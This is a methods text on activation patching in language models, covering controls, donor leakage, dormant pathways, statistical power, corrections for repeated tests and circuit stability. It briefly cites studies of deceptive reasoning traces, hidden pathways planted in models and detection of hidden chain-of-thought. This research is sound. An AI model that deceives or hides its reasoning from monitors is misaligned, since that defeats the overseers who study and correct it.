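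The difficulty of correction has a simpler explanation than an attractor. By step 1, "Yangon" has already begun to appear in the text. A patch at layer 24 leaves the false token's keys and values in the lower layers, where later tokens can still attend to them, and a sensible continuation then describes Yangon. A longer window overwrites more of the false text's states with states from the correct text, which could explain why it corrects more answers. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input to later steps, and that the method measures the consequences of this difference rather than its mechanism.

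The same explanation fits a preliminary experiment in which Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination from the residual stream. The signal returned within two or three steps, as it would if the model read the false words again. Merrill and Srivastava's resampling experiments show that written text can influence later output without any patch. Depending on the model, 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive traces contained a sentence that raised the chance of a deceptive ending by more than 30 percentage points.

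The asymmetry may arise partly because the model rarely answered the eight prompts correctly without a patch, and because a disrupted answer can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. The text in the context doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself, since a correct first token should make a true continuation more likely, just as a false one makes it less likely.

A joint patch could also correct the run in one step. If the runs differ only in their first generated token, replacing the state at that position in every layer, starting with the embedding, gives the recipient the same cache as the donor. The recipient is then as likely to answer correctly as a run that began with the correct token. The failure of patches at one layer and one step therefore doesn't show that correction needs several steps.

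## Controls and what a joint patch can show

A joint patch that gives the recipient run all of the donor's states at one layer is certain to produce the donor's answer, as in the Canberra experiment. Full recovery is therefore no evidence about any one position. Smaller joint patches have a milder form of the same problem, because overwriting more sites copies more of the donor run, whether or not the sites were well chosen.

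### The effect of patching more sites

Suppose a layer has 20 positions that act independently. In denoising, their separate recovery scores add up to 1, so a random set of $k$ positions recovers $k/20$ on average, whether all 20 contribute equally or one contributes everything. Five random positions would recover 0.25 on average, so a recovery of 0.30 from five carefully chosen positions is weak evidence, while a recovery of 0.90 is much stronger.

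Interactions bend this line. The table gives the average recovery of random sets in three idealised cases.

| Positions patched | Independent effects | Either of two positions suffices | Both of two positions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The experimenter therefore has to measure the baseline by patching random sets of sites of the same size. Patching both chosen and random sets at several sizes gives two curves, and the gap between them is the evidence for the choice of sites. Heimersheim and Nanda reason similarly about circuits, saying that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

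Random sites should resemble the chosen ones in everything except how they were selected. Patching has no effect at positions before the prompts first differ, so a random set with many such positions is too weak a control. If the chosen sites form an unbroken span in one layer, each random set should be an unbroken span in the same layer.

Patching more components doesn't always have a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, in the name task, noising all 144 attention heads did less damage than noising only the 26 heads in the circuit, both on average and on 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs. A small set can also score too well, because some heads push against the correct answer. If an experimenter leaves those heads out, restoring half of the helpful components may give full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

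### Controls for what the patch carries

Suppose an experimenter patches several sites in the problem about Ann's apples (3 + 4 = 7, doubled to 14) with states from the donor run in which she buys 6, and the model answers 18. The table lists controls that test whether these sites carry the sum.

| Control | What the experimenter patches in | Rival explanation | Result if the sites carry the sum |
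|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from another problem | States from a question about, say, train times | Any foreign state has this effect | 18 is no more common than without a patch |
| Donor sharing only the intermediate value | States from "Ben has 5 pens, buys 4 and gives away 3" (sum 9, answer 6) | The patch transfers the donor's answer or wording | 18 |
| Donor with the same wrong answer | For a recipient that wrongly answers 16, states from another run that answers 16 | Any disturbance dislodges the error | The answer stays 16 |
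| Random vectors of matched norm | Changes of the same length in random directions | The size of the change matters, not its content | 18 is no more common than without a patch |
| Random sites of equal number | The original donor's states, at other sites | Any set of this size would do | Recovery is lower |

The same-wrong-answer control is for experiments that correct a model's mistakes. A model that wrongly answers 16 may have scored the correct answer, 14, almost as high, so any disturbance could change its answer to 14. Akarlar used this kind of control by patching from another hallucinated run on the same prompt.

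A random vector with the same norm (length) as the donor vector can change the recipient's state much more than the donor vector does. Suppose the donor and recipient vectors both have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. Patching in the donor vector moves the state by about 4.5. Patching in a random vector of length 10 moves it by about 14, three times as far, because a random vector is almost perpendicular to the recipient's state in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A fairer control adds a random vector of length 4.5 to the recipient's state.

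A random direction is a weak control because it is unlikely to resemble anything the model normally computes. Real states from an unrelated run are a stronger one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states as a control, along with ablation and tests on new families of prompts. For a joint patch, all the unrelated states should come from the same run, so that they are as consistent with each other as the original donor's states were.

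### Donor leakage

A patch may also succeed because of donor leakage, in which the donor's states already contain its final answer. This can happen in the higher layers or at later generation steps. Copying those states moves the answer into the recipient, which then has nothing left to compute. Joint patches are especially prone to leakage because one site that holds the answer is enough to make the whole set look important.

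The donor in which Ann buys 6 can't reveal leakage. Its own answer is 18, which is also what the recipient gets by doubling a transferred 9. Ben's problem separates the two explanations because its sum is 9 but its answer is 6. After patching Ben's states into Ann's run, the experimenter can interpret the answer as follows:

- 18 suggests that the recipient doubled the transferred 9.
- 6 suggests that the patch transferred Ben's final answer.
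- 14 means that the patch had no effect, or that the model recomputed the sum from the prompt.
- Any other number suggests that the patch disrupted the calculation.

The test becomes stronger when the experimenter changes the intermediate value and predicts each new answer in advance. With donor sums of 8, 9 and 11, a recipient whose problem doubles the sum should answer 16, 18 and 22. If the problem triples the sum instead, the same donor states should produce 24, 27 and 33. Finished answers stored in the donor states could not explain both sets of results.

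The patch could still be carrying Ben's 5 and 4 instead of their sum, with the recipient adding them. A donor that reaches 9 by subtraction can help distinguish these cases. If the patch copies the operands from "12 − 3" into a recipient that adds, the recipient gets 15 and answers 30. If it copies the result, the recipient answers 18. The test fails if the patch copies the instruction to subtract along with the operands, because the recipient then answers 18 too.

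A site can hold both the sum and the final answer, in which case the model may favour 18 on some prompts and 6 on others. Comparing the logits of both numbers with those in the unpatched run shows whether the patch raised one or both. The experimenter also needs to know how often the model answers 18 without any patch.

### States that don't fit together

Even when every vector in a joint patch comes from an ordinary run, the model may never produce that combination of vectors itself. For example, after the patch to Ann's problem, one state represents 9 while the cache still contains 3 and 4. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable unless the patch replaces everything relevant. But an experimenter can avoid giving the recipient two incompatible totals, which happens when the state at one site comes from a donor with a sum of 9 and the state at the next site comes from a donor with a sum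 of 11.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason why combining parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and so outside the disc. The paper proves that unless the natural region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes, some such mixture falls outside it.

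Their proof is about the entries of a single vector, but we can treat the states at all positions as one long vector. A joint patch at some positions then mixes that vector's coordinates in the same way.

Two controls help measure the damage. The first uses a donor with the same sum as the recipient, such as a version in which Ann has 2 apples and buys 5. Patching in its states should leave the answer at 14, so if the model often gets it wrong, the mismatch itself is harmful. The second control takes the states for half the sites from one donor with a sum of 9 and the rest from another donor with the same sum. If recovery is much lower than with a single donor, the patch works best when the states also match in something besides the sum.

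### Dormant pathways

Grant and colleagues call the unnatural state a patch creates harmless if it differs from natural states only in directions that the later computation ignores, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to two B inputs makes the network classify both as A. For one input it does this through a unit that normally signals A, and for the other only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The output alone doesn't distinguish these cases. They also show that a patch with no visible side effect in one context can change the answer in another, and recommend testing patches in several contexts.

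Patching only part of a vector can create the same problem. Suppose one entry of an MLP's internal vector is 2 in the donor and 0 in the recipient, but later layers ignore it. A second entry is 0 in both runs, though a positive value would change the answer. Replacing the whole vector gives the recipient $(2, 0)$, which has no effect. Now suppose the experimenter replaces only the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor's component is $\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's is 0, so the patched vector is

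$$(0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1).$$

The second entry is now active even though it was 0 in both runs, and the answer changes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They optimised a direction for its effect on the output and found one in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, although that layer contributes very little to the name task. They argue that patches to parts of the residual stream are less vulnerable to this illusion. A simple warning sign is a partial patch that has a much larger effect than patching the whole component.

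In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the next weights ignore and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The third unit carries the signal. Replacing its value on input 1 with its value on input 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. When the ignored part of the direction is removed, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8, so a correct explanation fails the test.

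They also consider the evidence from real models weak, because patches in MLP layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the drop in logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. The toy network shows that the test can give false positives, but it doesn't show that dormant pathways are harmless when they do occur.

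Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether patches produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and could fire only after an intervention. If a patch produced the expected answer with the pathway on but not with it off, it had relied on the planted pathway.

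On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of how far a patched state is from natural ones failed to detect such cases. Their AUROC scores were 0.21 to 0.46. The AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones were.

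*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, uses a distance of this kind. It flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to normal variation, exceeds 2. It then labels the flagged state pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. Liu and Chen's results suggest caution about these labels, because Mahalanobis distance had AUROC scores between 0.28 and 0.82 in their tests and genuine successes also have large effects. The threshold of 2 also looks too low for whole vectors. Normally distributed vectors with 768 entries have a typical distance of about 28, so the library would flag nearly every natural state unless it rescales the distance.

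Liu and Chen had more success by testing the computation after the patch. They forced every later MLP neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This test detected patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

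In the models without planted pathways, patches of whole residual vectors almost never relied on out-of-range neurons. Optimised searches were more prone to this. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the search had to avoid the main directions carrying the signal, about 30% of its successes in a verb agreement task showed signs of such reliance. Liu and Chen call these candidate cases, since nobody knows the true mechanism there.

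The result for whole vectors is reassuring about ordinary single-site patches, but less so about joint patches. Each intervention replaced a state at one position, and the test covered only MLP neurons at the final position. When a patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism because of an unusual combination of normal values, the test detected it at most 2.6% of the time. A joint patch with conflicting states is likely to produce such combinations, and this test could miss nearly all of them.

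### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Claims about a set of sites depend on the prompts, the failing run and a threshold, such as a recovery score of 0.9. The following definitions apply once all three are fixed.

| Claim | Meaning | Supporting experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The set is sufficient | Restoring these sites recovers the behaviour | Denoise the whole set |
| The set is necessary | The behaviour fails if all these sites lose their normal states | Noise the whole set |
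| Each site is necessary | The behaviour fails if any one site loses its normal state | Noise each site alone |
| The set is minimal | No smaller part of the set is sufficient | Denoise every smaller part |
| The set is the smallest | No sufficient set has fewer sites | Search all sets with fewer sites |

If either of two positions can supply a fact, each position is sufficient and minimal by itself, and neither is necessary, although the pair is necessary. If the model needs both positions, each is necessary, and only the pair is sufficient. Noising also needs the controls described above, because any patch that disrupts the model enough can destroy an answer. A change from 14 to a predicted 18 is better evidence that the site carries the sum than a change to an arbitrary number.

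A sufficient set may be only a cross-section of the circuit. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary Nobel circuit, restoring the final neuron's output is enough to produce "Prize", although that neuron is only the last step. With path patching, where a patch affects only one chosen connection, restoring two connections is sufficient, but the model needs three intact connections when the experimenter noises all the others. To test a complete circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives.

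Sufficient sets are rarely unique. In the Canberra experiment, the positions at each of the model's 30 layers formed a sufficient set, and no two of these sets share a site. Sufficiency also doesn't show that the model uses the sites in an ordinary run. Ardoin and colleagues used a patch to make a neutral placeholder token carry a whole instruction, which it never does without one. Sufficiency may be enough for an engineer who only wants to control the output. Liu and Chen also distinguish controlling the output from identifying the model's natural mechanism, and they direct their test at claims about the mechanism.

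Noising a successful run gives better evidence of which sites the model ordinarily uses, but it can miss a site if other sites are redundant with it. A site's effect can even change sign depending on which other sites are changed too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after they ablated the name movers.

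Removing sites from a set one at a time doesn't prove that the set is minimal. Suppose a sufficient set contains both tokens of "White House" and a later site that already holds the answer. Leaving either token out of the patch may create a mismatched name that disrupts the model's output, so both tokens appear necessary. Leaving both out restores the recipient's name, and the later site may then be sufficient by itself. With five sites, testing every smaller non-empty subset takes 30 runs per prompt pair, compared with five for single removals.

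## Sample size, repeated tests and statistical power

An experimenter who tests a patch on too few prompts can miss a small but real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Patching several positions together can raise power, because small effects may add up to one that stands out from the variation between prompts. A sweep that tests hundreds of sites has the opposite problem, because some sites will appear to matter by chance.

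### How a joint patch raises power

Suppose five positions each add 0.1 to the recovery score, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, whether the experimenter patches one position or all five. The number of prompts needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the average effect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. One position needs (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.1)² = 196 prompts. All five together have an effect of 0.5, so they need only about 8. The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples, and a t-test would need about 10.

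This gain depends on the effects adding up. If the five positions hold copies of the same information, patching them all might recover only 0.2, and the experimenter would need 49 prompts. If the positions work only in combination, the gain is larger than in the example.

The standard deviation may also grow with the number of positions. For $k$ positions with equal effects and equal standard deviations,

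$$\frac{n_{\text{joint}}}{n_{\text{single}}} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the effects of any two positions across prompts. The table applies this to the five positions.

| Correlation between positions | Standard deviation of the joint effect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 118 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 196 |

The original example therefore assumes a slightly negative correlation. This correlation can arise if the model stores a fact at different positions on different prompts, so that one position has a large effect and the others have little. A positive correlation arises if some prompts are sensitive to any patch. In the extreme case, the joint patch has five times the effect and standard deviation of a single-position patch, so it has no more statistical power.

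A joint patch also doesn't show which positions mattered. An effect of 0.5 could come from a single position or from five positions that contribute 0.1 each. Patching each position separately on the same 8 prompts would probably detect an effect of 0.5 at one position, but detecting an effect of 0.1 would again take 196 prompts.

Other comparisons need more prompts than detecting the joint effect does. If a random set of five positions recovers 0.25 and the chosen set recovers 0.5, detecting the difference of 0.25 takes about 31 prompts, assuming the difference still has a standard deviation of 0.5. An interaction estimate combines three measured effects, so if their errors are independent and equally large, detecting an interaction takes three times as many prompts as detecting a single effect of the same size.

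### Counting the tests

A sweep over 20 prompt positions and 5 generation steps in each of 28 layers covers 700 sites. If none of them has any effect, testing each at a 5% threshold produces 35 false positives on average. The same sites form 244,650 pairs, and testing every pair would produce about 12,000 false positives if no pair had an effect. The 25 positions in a single layer have more than 33 million subsets.

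*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known warning about repeated tests. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. When they didn't correct for testing thousands of locations, parts of the brain appeared to respond.

The table compares three corrections on invented p-values for five positions. The columns give the limit for each p-value when the overall level is 5%.

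| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests and accepts only the position with the smallest p-value. Holm starts with the same limit, relaxes it after each success and stops at the first failure, which gives three positions. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value within the limit for its rank and accepts that position and all those with smaller p-values, which gives four. It controls the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, so it suits a first search better than a claim about one particular site.

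With a Bonferroni correction over 700 sites, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 580 prompts instead of 196. An experimenter who chooses one joint patch in advance doesn't need to correct for the other sites they could have tested.

Correcting for multiple tests can make a significant result impossible in a small experiment. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that a one-sided signed-rank test on $B$ inputs can't return a p-value below $2^{-B}$. A Bonferroni correction over 28 layers therefore requires at least 10 inputs, and one over 700 sites requires at least 14. A useful test needs far more inputs than these minimums. In an example where half of the changes were exactly zero, the minimum was 13 inputs, but 50% power required about 70.

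Some recent studies correct for repeated tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 18 combinations of model and intervention, and all six activation-patching results remain below the 5% threshold. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* applies the same correction across the layers of each model when comparing internal states.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests by the claim they support. Seven of the 16 results in its main group were significant before Holm correction and six after it. The paper also warns that a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is zero. A confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.03 would be good evidence that patching a site alone has little effect, while one from −0.2 to 0.3 would be too wide to tell.

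### The best site in a sweep

Correcting p-values for repeated tests doesn't remove the upward bias in the largest measured effect. Suppose a patch has no effect in any of 28 layers, and each layer's average recovery has a standard error of 0.1, as it would with 25 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the best layer would have an average recovery of about 0.2 by chance, and the best of 700 sites would have about 0.3.

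A similar problem occurs when researchers choose a direction in activation space instead of a site. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how strongly a direction separated 16 contrasting pairs of prompts. For one model, the estimate was 8.37 standard deviations, above its own 95% confidence interval of 3.64 to 7.95. According to the paper, this happened because the method picks the direction that works best on those particular pairs.

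The simplest remedy is to choose sites on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. With 200 prompts, the experimenter might use 100 for each. All trials of a prompt have to go in the same set, because a second trial of the same prompt isn't new evidence about other prompts.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched Pythia-410M for attention heads that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. They used 48 rows per count for selection and 96 for evaluation. But three of their four ordering rules allow only one sequence for each count, so all the rows for a given count repeat the same prompt. They therefore report no confidence interval over prompts for these three rules.

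In another test, they selected eight heads using symbolic yes/no prompts, then ablated them on new material. The model had to judge which of two states, such as an item being open or closed, had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets of heads matched by size and layer.

If there are too few prompts to split, the experimenter can repeat the whole search under conditions where there is no real effect to find. Li and colleagues specify a test in which they randomly swap the high-count and low-count labels within each pair of prompts and search for heads again, repeating this 99 times. If the real score is higher than all 99 scores from the swapped labels, the p-value is 0.01.

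Dura and colleagues include the selection step in their control for joint patches. They insert random activations into each attention head, rank the heads by how well this happens to restore the answer, and patch the top-ranked heads together. The control therefore benefits from selection as much as the real patch does. Real states from an unrelated run would again be a stronger control than random activations.

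### Prompts and trials

Running 8 prompts three times each gives 24 trials but not 24 independent ones. If the model almost always gets one prompt right and another wrong, repeating them says little about a ninth prompt. For $n$ prompts with $m$ trials each, the effective number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between trials of the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, the 24 trials are worth 12. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 8, and only with a correlation of 0 are they worth 24.

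Each additional trial on the same prompt adds less information. If the correlation between those trials is 0.5, even an unlimited number of trials on 8 prompts would be equivalent to only 16 independent trials, fewer than the 27 obtained by running 27 prompts once each. Comparing two conditions on the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, because it cancels out differences between prompts that affect both conditions equally.

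Confidence intervals can account for the dependence between trials of the same prompt. In a cluster bootstrap, the experimenter draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the trials of each prompt together, and recalculates the effect. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Li and colleagues use this method and keep two versions of a question in the same cluster when they share the same evidence. They don't repeat the selection of heads in each bootstrap sample, so their intervals don't include the uncertainty from that selection.

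### Re-examining the hallucination study

Akarlar ran three trials on each of eight prompts in a study of true and false continuations, and reports four different correction rates for a patch at layer 20 and step 1.

| Part of the study | Corrected, out of 24 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Window sweep, one-step window | 3 | 12.5% |
| Layer sweep | 5 | 20.8% |
| Step sweep | 7 | 29.2% |
| Comparison with controls | 8 | 33.3% |

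The last figure may be mislabelled, since the layer sweep gives 33.3% for layer 24. Even if all four figures are correct, they differ by about as much as would be expected by chance. If the true rate were 24%, the number of corrections in 24 independent trials would have a standard deviation of 2.1. The four counts have a standard deviation of 2.2.

This matters for the claim that correction needs a longer intervention, because the rise from 12.5% to 33.3% between the one-step and four-step windows covers the same range as these four measurements of a single step. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of 0.17 for 3 of 24 against 8 of 24. Combining the one-step results from the three sweeps gives a rate of 15 of 72, or 20.8%, and a p-value of 0.27 against the four-step window.

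Detecting a true difference between 12.5% and 33.3% with 80% power takes about 63 independent trials per condition. Correcting for a choice among 28 layers raises this to about 126. The true difference may well be smaller than the observed one, and detecting a rise from 12.5% to 22.5% would take about 225 trials per condition even without that correction.

The layer sweep also gives no good evidence that layer 24 is special for correction or layer 20 for corruption. Of its 672 correction trials, 107 (15.9%) succeeded. If every layer had this same success rate and the trials were independent, at least one of the 28 layers would match layer 24's 8 successes in 24 trials, or beat it, about 54% of the time. Chance alone would give the layers' success rates a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, and the observed value is 6.7. The corruption rates also vary no more than chance would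 predict, and a peak as high as the observed 87.5% would arise about 54% of the time.

Akarlar reports a p-value of 0.025 for 8 corrections in 24 patched trials against 5 in 48 unpatched samples. This is correct for a single test of independent trials, but it is far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0018 for 28 layers. The control that patched in a state from another hallucinated run had 3 corrections in 24 trials, so the p-value against it is 0.17, the same as for the window comparison. If we average the three trials for each prompt and use a one-sided signed-rank test, the smallest possible p-value with eight prompts is 0.0039, so no layer could have passed the Bonferroni threshold.

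Akarlar acknowledges much of this. He describes the best-layer results as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with the layers fixed in advance. Fixing the layer removes the need for the correction, so 100 trials would be enough to detect the observed difference if they were nearly independent. However, with three trials per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 50 independent trials. Patching all 27 prompts that had both true and false continuations, instead of eight, would have been an easy improvement.

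### How stable are circuit findings?

Most of the recent work on error bars in interpretability concerns circuits, where researchers select components from the results of many patches. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for individual connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and it often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated with gradients.

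Even with that much variation, it isn't hard to tell whether a connection matters at all. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the formula above gives a required sample size of just two prompts, though it isn't reliable for samples that small. Deciding which connections belong in the circuit is harder, because many have similar scores near the cutoff and small changes in the data can reverse their order.

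Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and the tasks they tested. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at that level of overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 samples, which corresponds to about 89 shared connections in 100.

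Changing the analysis could alter the circuit even more. In one model, different scoring and patching choices for the year task produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. Yet each circuit failed to reproduce the full model's prediction on about 20% of prompts.

Circuits that differ in structure may therefore still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits three times for each of five word-frequency conditions in five models. The circuits differed, but in the four larger models, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of their performance on a copying task. The researchers report that their negative result could have missed small advantages, because their test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. To check that the method can find real differences, they trained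 small transformers to use two separate rules, and the method distinguished them.

The effect of prompt wording is less clear. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, higher than the overlap between circuits from bootstrap samples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no overlap when GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase prompts for the verb task, and the other study looked for a separate circuit for each prompt. If a model does use different circuits for different templates, a precise result from a thousand prompts built on one template may not hold for another. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a related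 problem by seeking guarantees that a circuit won't change when the data set changes within set limits.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher also trace some extreme scores for individual prompts to a near-zero gap between the two unpatched runs, the same problem as in the TabPFN experiments. One circuit's error score reached 20 on a scale where 0 is perfect, although most prompts from the same template had low scores. Near-zero gaps can also distort average recovery scores. Suppose a patch closes 2 points of an 8-point gap on each of nine prompts, for a score of 0.25. On a tenth prompt, where the gap is only 0.1, the patch moves the output 1 point in the wrong direction, for a score of −10. The average score is −0.78. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 0.24, which describes the patch much better.

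If experimenters check their results five times at the 5% level as the data come in, and stop once the evidence looks strong enough, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. To avoid this, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks.

The width of the simplest of these sequences depends only on the sample size and the range of the scores. Adaptive sequences also become narrower when the scores vary little. For a 13-head circuit on the name task, with an average recovery of 0.972, the simple method needed 1,875 prompts to establish that recovery was at least 0.90, while the adaptive method needed 102. When searching for the best of several circuits, Asiaee recommends dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates.

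These methods require scores within a fixed range, so Asiaee clips recovery scores to between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for circuits with high recovery, but it can make a patch with no average effect look helpful. For example, a patch that scores −0.5 on half of the prompts and +0.5 on the other half averages 0 before clipping and 0.25 after. For small effects, it is safer to keep the negative scores and compare the result with a control.

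### Reporting checklist

- **Sample:** Give the number of prompts, templates and trials per prompt, and say which of these the analysis treats as independent.
- **Power:** State the smallest effect the experiment could detect with 80% power, especially if the result is negative.
- **Tests:** Count every layer, position, step and subset tested, including those left out of the final figures, and name the correction.
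- **Selection:** Say which prompts determined the choice of sites and which ones measured the effect. If they were the same, repeat the selection in the control.
- **Joint patches:** Report the joint effect alongside the single effects and the effect of random sets of equal size.
- **Error bars:** Explain how they were calculated and what they cover. The guidelines printed in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) also ask whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error.
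- **Gaps:** Report the average gap between the unpatched runs and how the analysis treats prompts where it is close to zero.
- **Stability:** Repeat the search on resampled prompts and on new wordings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also recommends several kinds of altered prompts.
- **Repeated conditions:** If the same condition appears in several parts of the study, report all its results together.

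## Testing whether latent reasoning steps are needed

Some language models reason in latent thought vectors instead of written steps and produce readable text only for the answer. Before studying what these vectors encode, an experimenter should check whether the answer depends on them. If it doesn't, an intermediate result found in one of them may have played no part in producing the answer.

### How Coconut and CODI work

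Most patching studies of latent reasoning use Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both are methods of fine-tuning an existing language model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, describe how the resulting models run. A special token after the question starts the latent mode. The model then uses its final-layer state at each position as the input for the next position, and repeats this a fixed number of times, often six. Another special token ends the latent mode, and the model writes its answer as usual. In simplified form:

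```
h = final_state(question + start_token)
for t in 1 ... 6:
    z = h                      # CODI: z = small_network(h)
    if t == patched_step:
        z = replacement        # the patch site
    h = next_step(z, cache)
answer = decode(end_token, cache)
```

Coconut learns this in stages. Suppose the training text for Ann's problem contains the steps "3 + 4 = 7" and "7 × 2 = 14". The model first trains on the full text. In the next stage, latent steps replace the first written step, and the model still writes the second. Further stages replace more of the text until only the answer remains. Dilgren and Wiegreffe added two latent steps in each of three stages when training GPT-2 on arithmetic. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) added one latent step per stage on a logic data set, with five passes through the data in each stage. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking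 the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that the training loss covers only the visible text, so nothing directly specifies what a latent vector should contain.

CODI trains written and latent reasoning side by side. Its loss includes a term that pulls the hidden state at a key token in the latent version towards the state in the written version.

Both methods suit step-by-step patching because every problem in a data set gets the same small number of steps, so the experimenter can match steps across problems by number.

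A patch to a latent vector also has a wider effect than the Louvre patch did, because it replaces the input at that position and so changes the position's keys and values in every layer. However, the previous position's cache entries stay the same, and they still reflect most of the computation that produced the original vector.

### Stopping the latent steps early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with both methods on three data sets. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic word problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA contain logic problems about invented categories, with statements such as "Every bompus is a wumpus".

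They ended the latent mode after 0 to 5 steps and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six. Their stricter measure, the stable match, is the point from which the answer no longer changes. If a model answers 12, 7, 14, 9, 14, 14 and 14 after 0 to 6 steps, the stable match comes after 4 steps, or 67% of the reasoning. The table gives these averages and those for models that write out their reasoning.

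| Base model and data set | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
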